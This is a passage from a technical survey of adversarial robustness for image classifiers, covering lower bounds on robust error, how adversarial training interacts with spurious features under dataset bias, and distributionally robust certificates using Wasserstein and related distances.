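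A limit of zero on a sample is weak evidence about the distribution behind it. The pairing method finds the best classifier for these particular images, which does at least as well on them as the classifier that is best for the whole distribution, so the limit from a sample is on average too low. Pydi and Jog make the same point informally when they say that it isn't reasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier under very strong attacks. To fill the space between the images, they replaced each one with normally distributed noise around it. With a standard deviation of half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the limit for cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to at least 25%. There is no particular reason to think that this noise resembles the missing photographs, although developers do sometimes add such noise during training. The difference between 0 and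 25% mostly reflects how much the limit depends on assumptions about images nobody has collected.

More images from D would bring the computed limit closer to the limit for D, but the limit for T could be higher or lower. Suppose the makers of a dataset discarded every photograph on which their labelers disagreed, and these make up 4% of each class in T. If each one has a counterpart in the other class within 2ε, the lowest robust error on T is at least 2%, even if it is zero on D. A limit computed from a dataset of mostly difficult cases would instead be too high, and could make a budget that is manageable in use seem too large to defend against.

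### Well-separated classes

If no two examples from different classes are close, the lowest robust error is zero, and it is natural to ask whether real datasets are like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, one of them a subset of ImageNet:

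| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the researchers first excluded a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice under different labels.

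Yang and colleagues then prove that an r-separated distribution has a classifier with no robust error at any budget below r. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An example starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so after a change of less than r it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data, and that trained networks fall short because of the training methods.

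The proof concerns all the inputs that can occur, called the support of the distribution, but the measurements cover only the images that someone collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their conclusion that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the distribution assumes that the data represent the true support. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class, so one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of images from D lie that close to one. But this bound concerns only the distance to the 50,000 training images, and far more images could have been collected.

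The ℓ∞ distance also makes separation easy to achieve. Two CIFAR-10 images are more than 2ε apart if any one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Two photographs of different cats would usually be that far apart too, so a large distance between a cat and a horse may reflect how sparse the sample is more than how different the classes are. The zero limits from the pairing method depend on distances between the same kinds of benchmark images, so they are not independent support, although Yang and colleagues cite them as such.

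The effect of a biased sample on this argument depends on the kind of bias. Separation does not depend on how often each input occurs, so if T contains the same inputs as D in different proportions, the classes remain separated and the classifier from the proof has no robust error on T either. In the example with day and night scenes, a shift from 10% to 50% night scenes would do no harm. The conclusion fails when T contains inputs that D could never have produced, such as night scenes when D has none. These inputs may lie close to another class, and even if they do not, a classifier that measures distances to the daytime images may misclassify them.

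### Concentration of measure

Another line of work starts from the errors a classifier already makes. In high-dimensional spaces, a set with a small but noticeable probability can lie close to almost everything else, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. If the classifier's mistakes form such a set, the adversary can push most inputs into it with only a small change.

If inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, its errors can be reached from the fewest inputs when they form a half-space, the region beyond a flat boundary. This boundary is 2.33 from the centre. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 2.33 can then reach an error from half of all inputs, and one with a budget of 4.65 can do so from 99% of them. A typical input is about 55 from the centre, so these budgets are about 4% and 8% of its length.

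Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, and Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, set out to estimate the effect from samples. For a distribution P, they define

h(P, α, ε) = the smallest probability of the inputs within ε of E, over all sets E with P(E) ≥ α

A classifier with standard error α has an adversarial error of at least h(P, α, ε). The adversary succeeds if the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from that input's true label, so a perfect classifier would have no adversarial error. This definition matches the usual robust error when changes within the budget do not change the true label.

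Searching over all sets E is impossible, and with a finite sample it would also be misleading, because some set would always fit the sampled images by chance. The researchers therefore considered only simple sets. For ℓ∞ budgets, they grouped the images in the densest parts of the dataset into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and took everything outside the boxes as E. They prove that the estimate converges to h as the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates.

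On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they found a set of errors that covered 1.35% of the test images and that the adversary could reach from 8.28% of them. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was already close to these figures, with a standard error of 1.20% and an error of 10.70% under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the set covered 14.22% of the test images and could be reached from 29.21%, while the network had a standard error of 12.70% and an error of 52.96% under attack. Concentration therefore does not account for most of the network's vulnerability on CIFAR-10. A better search could only find a set that is harder to reach, which would strengthen this conclusion. But the result does not show that anyone can train a classifier whose errors fall in that set.

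The convergence theorem also gives no margin of error for estimates from a fixed sample, and the CIFAR-10 estimates depend on which images are used. In a run with a standard error of about 5%, the adversary reached the set from 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images.

All of this assumes independent samples from the distribution of interest. With a biased sample, the estimate converges to the concentration of D. The method is especially sensitive to a shortage of unusual images, because the set E consists of images outside the dense clusters. A curated dataset contains few such images, so placing all the errors there appears to keep the error rate low. If unusual images are more common in T, the same errors produce a higher error rate there, even before any attack, and images that fill the gaps between clusters would let the adversary reach E from more places.

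Bounds based on concentration and pairing can be quite different for the same data. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a bound based only on concentration does not constrain a classifier with no standard error, while the pairing limit may still be positive. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) draws on both ideas, using optimal transport for general attacks and the high-dimensional geometry of each class for attacks with a distance budget.

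### Whether training can reach the optimum

The existence of an optimal robust classifier does not mean that adversarial training will find it. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that it can, in the sense that the network's robust loss on new examples comes arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any classifier could achieve. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only special data distributions, or only the error on the training set. Li and Telgarsky allow general distributions, including ones where the lowest robust error is high, but they need several other assumptions:

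| Part of the problem | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Data | Two classes and inputs of bounded size; training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the result holds |
| Adversary | At every training step, an idealised attack finds the worst allowed perturbation of every example |
| Network | One hidden layer, of which training changes only the incoming weights; the width grows more slowly than the number of examples |
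| Training | Gradient descent on the logistic loss, which ends while the weights are still close to their random starting values |
| Settings | The developers know how complex a near-optimal network must be, or adjust the width, step size and other settings to the number of examples in a prescribed way |
| Final answer | The developers choose the best threshold on the network's output |

These conditions are far from ordinary practice. In one version of the theorem, the width is the square root of the number of examples, so 50,000 images would need about 224 hidden units. The requirement to end training early has some practical support, because an adversarially trained network's robust error on test data often starts to rise while its error on training data keeps falling. But Li and Telgarsky note that their proof probably requires training to end well before the robust test error starts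 to rise. They leave open whether a similar result holds with a weaker attack such as projected gradient descent.

The threshold matters because a low loss does not guarantee a low robust error. Suppose the data consist of one positive and one negative input, and the adversary can turn either into the other. A network that gives the positive input a score of 0.001 and the negative one a score of −0.001 has almost the lowest possible loss. With the threshold at 0, the adversary can make it wrong every time. Moving the threshold to 0.002 makes the network label every input negative, so it is wrong only half the time. Li and Telgarsky show that, with the best threshold, the excess robust error is at most proportional to the square root of the excess loss.

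Biased class proportions distort the best threshold. On a bounded version of the two-class example, training that meets all of these assumptions would approach the classifier with a threshold of −1.10, since that is the optimum for D. Its robust error on T would approach 27.9%, and more examples from D would not reduce it. The 2026 results of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri share this limitation, and they compare the trained classifier only with the best classifier in a fixed class.

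## Training against an adversary on data with misleading correlations

Reweighting can correct the class proportions in D, but it does not stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation. Adversarial training may not stop this either. It discourages reliance on patterns that an attacker can easily disturb, but it favors features that still predict the label in D after an attack. The background of a photograph can be such a feature if it correlates with the label, because it can be as hard to disturb as the object in front of it.

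### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) introduced a simple model of this selection. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time.

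An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their average then has the distribution it normally has in the other class, so its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. This adversary can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

No classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy here. To withstand the attack, it has to follow the strong feature whenever the weak ones disagree with it, but in unaltered data the strong feature is nearly always wrong in those cases. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard error δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. For slightly stronger weak features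 and one type of linear classifier, they also prove that ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives standard and robust accuracy of p.

The conflict exists because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that image classification has no such inherent conflict. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that ordinary training may produce a fragile classifier even where a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

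Ilyas and colleagues also give general definitions. For them, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over D. In slightly simplified form, for (x, y) ~ D and perturbations δ within the budget:

Useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Usefulness and robust usefulness are both averages over D, so whether a feature is robust does not depend on T.

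### Training on non-robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features matter in real photographs by building a training set in which only those features were a good guide to the label. For each training image, they picked a new class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then gave it that class as its label. The altered images look mislabelled to a person, because a picture that plainly shows a dog may be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

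| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because the new classes are random, an image's visible content is almost useless for predicting its label, so the network must have learned mainly from the small alterations. The alterations could also have added faint traces of robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that attributes a small amount of test accuracy to such traces.

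The last row is a stricter test because all the training images of a class get the same wrong label. For example, every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call the dogs in the test set cats, and it would get nearly every test image wrong. The network trained on this data still reached 43.7% accuracy.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy under attack. They do not claim that every adversarial example exploits a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature's usefulness should also be tested under other learning paradigms.

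The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these accuracies show only that non-robust features predict the label in D. Some of these features may be by-products of how the images were collected, and others may predict the label everywhere. The experiment doesn't show which are which. Removing all non-robust features would also leave any misleading features that are robust.

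### When the robust feature is the spurious one

A spurious feature is one with a misleading correlation. A core feature has the same relationship to the label in D and T. Suppose a classifier may use only one of three features: a robust core feature, a robust spurious feature, or the average of many weak core features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Their accuracies are:

| Feature | D, unaltered | D, under attack | T, unaltered | T, under attack |
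|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak core features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Robust core feature | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Robust spurious feature | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the spurious one. This classifier is accurate on both D and T but has almost no robustness. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies entirely on the spurious feature, because that gives the best available accuracy under attack on D, 90%. Its robust accuracy on T is 50%, no better than guessing, although another classifier could have achieved 70%.

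More data from D would only confirm that the spurious feature is right 90% of the time on D. If the features are independent within each class, the total variation distance between D and T is 0.4. Leaving out the sampling term, the basic inequality then limits the robust error on T to 10% plus 40%, or 50%, which equals the actual error. About 100 labelled examples from T would usually be enough to show that the core feature is better on T.

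Letting the classifier combine the two robust features does not help. When they disagree, the spurious one is more often right in D, so the best combination for D always gives the same prediction as the spurious feature. With three independent core features of this kind, the best combination for D predicts against the spurious feature only when all three core features disagree with it. This raises robust accuracy on T to 66%, but a majority vote of the three core features alone would reach 78%.

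Research on spurious features often assumes that core features predict the training labels perfectly, as *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) does. The core feature is then the better predictor in ordinary training, but an attack can make it less accurate than the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature has a mean of 2 or −2, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is almost always right on unaltered data. With an attack budget of 1, it is still right 97.7% of the time, more often than the spurious feature. With a budget of 1.5, it is right only 84.1% of the time, so adversarial training switches to the spurious feature. Robust accuracy on T is then 50%, whereas using the core feature would give 84.1%.

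### Why attacks can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that the type of budget also affects this choice. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of normally distributed features. The number depends only on the core features and some noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. If a model with weights w has a mean squared error of σ² on unaltered data, its adversarial loss is

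σ² + 2√(2/π) · σ · A + A², where A = ε‖w‖

A is the furthest the adversary can move the prediction. The norm ‖w‖ depends on the type of budget. It is the Euclidean length of the weights for an ℓ2 budget, the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget, and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change over all features.

Suppose a model gives a core feature a weight of 1, and a spurious feature nearly copies it in D. Giving each feature a weight of 0.5 hardly changes the predictions but reduces A by 29% for an ℓ2 budget and by 50% for an ℓ1 budget, because the adversary must divide the budget between two features. For an ℓ∞ budget, A stays the same, since the adversary can change every feature by ε at once. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone gives almost the same predictions and reduces A by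 two thirds, even for an ℓ∞ budget.

Without an adversary, the best model in this setting gives the spurious features no weight, because they add no information beyond the core features. In calculations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it grew only when they made the values of the spurious features larger. When they changed the correlations, models that used all the features deteriorated more than models restricted to the core features.

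### Tests on image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same effect in twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. These covered two network sizes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five budgets for each attack. They compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same sizes.

One test measured reliance on backgrounds by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class or from images of random classes, then comparing accuracy on the two versions. The difference in accuracy was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, but in only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

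The other test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network on the training images. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

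Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, which complicates the comparison. The larger network trained with the largest ℓ2 budget classified 56% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for its ordinarily trained counterpart. However, lower accuracy would tend to shrink the gap between backgrounds, because the network has fewer correct classifications to lose. In relative terms, random backgrounds reduced this network's accuracy by 18.9% and the ordinary network's by 9.7%.

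Results on shifted benchmarks also suggest that the correlations are responsible. Adversarially trained networks did worse than expected from their ImageNet accuracy on photos of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. This did not happen on noisy or blurred images, which keep their usual backgrounds. All these tests measured standard accuracy, so they do not show how far robust accuracy falls when a correlation no longer holds.

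Bias can inflate a robustness result. In a further experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, by up to four times as much as accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who did not know about the tint could mistake this for a more robust network, but the improvement would be lost on images without the tints.

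### When attacks reduce reliance on spurious features

ℓ∞ training sometimes made networks less reliant on backgrounds, and Moayeri and colleagues concede that their theory does not explain this. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which it can happen. Their data have a core feature, whose mean is μ₁ or −μ₁ depending on the label, and a spurious feature, whose mean is μ₂ or −μ₂. The sign of the spurious feature's mean matches the label in a share ζ of the examples. Both features also contain normally distributed noise. The separability of a feature is its squared mean divided by the variance of its noise, so a highly separable feature is easy to read despite the noise.

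Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore train one linear classifier on unaltered data, use it to perturb the training examples once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

With ℓ∞ perturbations and moderate bias, the second classifier was more accurate over a broad range of separabilities. When the bias was severe, it was more accurate only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. Under severe bias, both types of perturbation could reduce accuracy when the spurious feature was more separable. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for "moderate" bias.

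Wang and colleagues analyse a classifier that maximises accuracy, but a least-squares classifier shows roughly the same pattern and is easy to work out by hand. Least squares gives each feature a weight proportional to its signal, the average of the feature times the label, divided by its variance within a class. The signal is μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one. Suppose μ₁ is 2 and the noise in both features has a standard deviation of 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 doesn't change the variances but lowers both signals by 0.5, which is 25% of the core feature's signal.

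| ζ | μ₂ | Spurious signal before | After | Loss | Weight relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 42% | Falls |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 28% | Falls |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 56% | Falls |
| 0.95 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 19% | Rises |

At ζ = 0.80, the spurious feature loses relative weight even when it is more separable than the core feature, because its frequent mismatches with the label already weaken its signal. At ζ = 0.95, mismatches are rare, and the outcome depends mostly on which feature is more separable.

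An ℓ2 adversary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Least squares gives the spurious feature little weight relative to its signal, because that feature's mean sometimes has the wrong sign, which makes it vary more within each class. The adversary therefore mainly changes the core feature. In the table's first row, an ℓ2 budget of 0.71 removes 35% of the core signal and only 10% of the spurious signal, so the classifier trained on the perturbed data relies more on the spurious feature.

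The two papers agree about ℓ2 attacks, and their results for ℓ∞ attacks are compatible because they start from different baselines. In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, ordinary training already ignores the spurious features, so adversarial training can't reduce their weight. In the data of Wang and colleagues, noise obscures some of the core feature's information about the label, so ordinary training also uses the spurious feature, and training against an attack can reduce its weight. Both papers find that ℓ∞ training favours a spurious feature that is strong compared with the core one. The mixed results for the ten ℓ∞-trained networks are consistent with this finding, but nobody has measured how separable backgrounds and objects are for those networks.

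The evidence for the 2026 result is narrower. Wang and colleagues used artificial data with two features and linear classifiers, and their theoretical comparison uses a budget of only 0.01. Their printed formula for accuracy within a group lacks a factor of one half and can exceed 1. Simulations that do not depend on the formula gave the same pattern, including some that updated the attack at every training step. A developer working with photographs can't yet use these conditions to predict the direction of adversarial training's effect, and would have to compare the trained networks on images where the correlation does not hold.

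### The equilibrium of adversarial training

These failures might still come from stopping training too early, before the classifier and the adversary have settled on their best strategies. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial training as a game between the two. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

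The classifier in this game is linear, and the adversary can change each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget). Balcan and colleagues assume that feature i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and that the features are independent given the label. The features may otherwise have any distribution, but it is the same in training and testing. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε.

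Balcan and colleagues study a version of adversarial training in which the classifier and the adversary take turns making the best possible response to the other's last move. This process may never converge. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.01 in the positive class and the adversary's budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts its mean to −0.01, and the next classifier learns a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the mean to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that training does not converge when there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

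They also prove that an equilibrium exists, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier gives no weight to non-robust features. One can find this classifier by writing the worst attack as a formula in the classifier's weights and minimising the resulting loss directly. They tested this method and alternating best responses on artificial data with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating best responses gave 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation gave 70% on both.

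Ordinary adversarial training may suffer less from this problem, since it usually recomputes the attack after every small update instead of fully retraining the classifier. Balcan and colleagues tested this on handwritten zeros and ones. With one update per attack, the two methods reached similar robust accuracy, but the alternating method became much worse with more updates per attack.

Reaching the equilibrium does not protect against dataset bias, because whether a feature counts as robust depends on its mean over D. Suppose the robust core and spurious features from the one-feature example take the values +1 and −1. In the positive class, the core feature then has a mean of 0.4, and the spurious feature has a mean of 0.8 in D and 0 in T. A budget of 0.5 can't change the sign of either feature, but it exceeds the core feature's mean, so the core feature counts as non-robust and the equilibrium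 classifier gives it no weight.

This happens because the game's loss penalises wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are. If the classifier used the core feature alone, with a small weight b, the loss under attack would fall by 0.5b on the 70% of examples where the feature is right and rise by 1.5b on the other 30%, an average increase of 0.1b. The equilibrium classifier therefore uses only the spurious feature, and its robust accuracy is 90% on D and 50% on T.

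## Certifying over a set of possible true distributions

Since even the best classifier for D can fail on T, developers who do not know T, but believe it lies close to D, can aim for a guarantee on every distribution within a stated distance of D. Distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst of them:

min over θ of [ max over Q with distance(Q, D) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] ]

Here ℓ is the loss. The distributions within radius ρ of D form a "ball". If T lies inside the ball, the loss on T is at most the worst-case loss over the ball. How useful this bound is depends on the distance and the radius.

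### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. If each distribution is a heap of sand, a transport plan states how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The distance is the average journey of a grain under the cheapest plan. More generally, for plans M that pair examples z from P with examples z′ from Q,

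W_p(P, Q) = min over M of ( E_M[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average journey length. Higher values of p give long journeys more weight. W∞ is the length of the longest journey under the plan that makes that length as small as possible.

Suppose turning a day scene into a night scene changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 10. If the share of night scenes rises from 10% to 50%, 40% of the images must change from day to night, so W₁ is 4, W₂ is about 6.3 and W∞ is 10, while the total variation distance is 0.4. Adding the date stamp from the earlier example gives a total variation distance of 1, but if the stamp changes each image by an ℓ2 distance of 2, no Wasserstein distance exceeds 2. Wasserstein distances therefore suit small changes to many images better than changes in proportions.

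An attacker changes images but not their true labels, so robustness researchers usually set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. Two distributions with different class proportions are then infinitely far apart, because turning one into the other requires changing some labels. A user who expects T to have different class proportions from D has to reweight the classes in D first.

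### The ball behind an ordinary robustness guarantee

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, by Bai, He and colleagues, points out that training against a W∞ ball of radius ε is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training with budget ε. If T lies in this ball, a transport plan pairs each example from T with an example from D that has the same label and is at most ε away. The adversary could have turned the D example into the T example, so the standard error on T is at most the robust error on D. No smaller bound holds for the whole ball, because the adversary's altered examples also form a distribution inside it.

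This guarantee uses the entire budget on the shift, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also alters inputs from T. If T is at distance s from D, the shift and the attack together can move an input by up to s + ε, so the robust error on T at budget ε is at most the robust error on D at budget s + ε.

In the earlier example of medical readings with equal classes, suppose the instrument used in T reads 0.5 too high. With a threshold of 0 and ε = 1, the robust error is 15.9% on D and 18.8% on T, and the bound is 30.9%. The bound is loose because it allows each class to shift in its own worst direction, while the instrument shifts both upwards.

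Few real distribution shifts fit in a W∞ ball of the usual size. With a budget of 8/255, every image in T would have to be a near copy of an image that D could produce. Switching to a slightly noisier camera might meet this condition, but adding a new kind of scene would not, even if it made up one image in a million.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for such exceptions. It lets a share τ of the examples move any distance, while the rest move by at most s. The exceptions add at most τ to the error:

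robust error on T at ε ≤ robust error on D at (s + ε) + τ

When s = 0, this reduces to the total variation inequality. A user who expects a noisier camera and 5% new scenes could choose s to match the noise and set τ to 0.05.

### Attackers with an average budget

When p is finite, the radius limits the average change, so an adversary can change easy images less and hard ones more. Suppose a classifier already misclassifies 20 of 100 images, would misclassify 20 more after a change of 4 per pixel value, and would misclassify the other 60 after a change of 12. An adversary limited to 8 on every image reduces accuracy to 60%. With a W₂ radius of 8, the squared changes may add up to 6,400, which is enough for the 20 easier images and 42 of the harder ones, so accuracy falls to 18%. With a W₁ radius of 8, accuracy falls to 0%.

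Bai and colleagues built an attack of this kind and tried it on top networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. With a W₂ budget, the attack changes each CIFAR-10 image in proportion to how steeply its loss rises. The usual loss is a poor guide here, because it keeps rising on images that are already misclassified and the adversary wastes budget on them. Bai and colleagues therefore used a loss that is constant on those images. The average accuracies were:

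| Budget | Standard attacks, same limit for every image | W₂ attack, usual loss | W₂ attack, adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 61.69% |

The networks lost 12 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the budget applied on average. As with any attack, this gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

Bai and colleagues also estimate accuracy without running a full attack. For a small radius δ, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus δ times an average of the loss gradients' sizes. Suppose correctly classified images have an average loss of 0.2, misclassified ones have 1.8, and accuracy is 85%, so the overall average is 0.44. If the attack raises this to 0.68 and the averages within the two groups stay the same, accuracy must have fallen to 70%. If some of the increase comes from images that remain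 correctly classified, accuracy is higher than 70%.

For 100 images and one common architecture, this calculation took about half a second, compared with 401 seconds for a standard set of attacks. However, it is reliable only for small budgets. An image that has just crossed the boundary usually has a lower loss than a typical misclassified image, so an attack that succeeds on many images changes the group averages. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound was above the measured result for some networks, so it is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

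### A certificate that puts a price on movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derive an actual certificate. They usually measure the cost of a move by its squared length, so their radius ρ compares with ε², and a typical change of 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 0.01. Checking every distribution in the ball is impossible, but the worst case has an equivalent form that involves only D:

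max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ ℓ ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E_D[ φ_γ ] )

φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of ( ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² )

For each example z₀, the adversary looks for the altered version z with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for the change. The number γ sets how heavily a given change is penalized.

One half of the equality is easy to prove. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss at any altered example z is at most φ_γ(z₀) + γ‖z − z₀‖². Averaging this over a transport plan bounds the expected loss by E_D[φ_γ] plus γ times the average squared move, and the average squared move is at most ρ. The right-hand side is therefore a valid upper bound for every γ. Proving that the best γ makes the bound exact requires a longer duality argument.

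Suppose the loss rises by 2 per unit of change in its steepest direction. The adversary's best move then gains 1/γ after subtracting the penalty, so the bound is the ordinary loss plus 0.01γ + 1/γ. This addition is smallest at γ = 10, where it equals 0.2, the slope of 2 times the typical change of 0.1.

Computing φ_γ for a neural network means finding the maximum of a complicated function. Sinha and colleagues make this manageable by requiring a smooth loss, one whose gradient changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If γ is larger than L, the penalty makes the function curve downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak that an ordinary step-by-step search will find. Networks built from ReLUs have no such L because a ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst case for these networks is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth alternatives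 such as the exponential linear unit.

The penalty γ cannot go below L, which also limits the useful radius. The certificate holds for any ρ, but the term γρ quickly makes it loose as ρ grows. It is tight when ρ equals the average squared distance the adversary moves the examples at penalty γ. For larger budgets the training method still runs, but without its guarantee. In tests on MNIST, it did as well as or better than ordinary adversarial training against small attacks and worse against large ones. Even at the penalty used in training, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images, so the values computed for the rest could be too low.

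The certificate also needs an allowance for sampling error. The theorem's allowance covers every classifier the network could represent. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. For a classifier that is already trained, a fresh test set gives a much smaller allowance. If the loss lies between 0 and M, so does φ_γ, and Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. With 10,000 test examples and a γ fixed in advance, the allowance is about 0.012M at 95% confidence.

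The result limits the loss, but the user probably cares about errors. With the common cross-entropy loss, a misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69. If the worst-case loss is 0.1, the worst-case error rate is therefore at most 14.4%.

### Multiplying the radius by the sensitivity

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* gives a simpler bound, based on W₁ and a loss between 0 and 1:

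loss on T ≤ loss on D + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f

L_f limits how fast the network's output changes with the input, and L_ℓ limits how fast the loss changes with the output. Their product therefore limits how fast the loss changes with the input. If examples move by ρ on average, the average loss can change by at most ρ times this product.

If L_ℓ is 2 and L_f is 10, the sensitivity is 20. With a radius of 0.01, the loss on T can exceed the loss on D by at most 0.20, so a loss of 0.05 on D guarantees a loss of at most 0.25 on T. With a radius of 0.05, the allowed increase is 1 and the bound is useless. For a single input variable, the distance between two samples of equal size is the average gap between their sorted values. For example, readings of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90 from D and 0.21, 0.42 and 0.90 from T are 0.01 apart.

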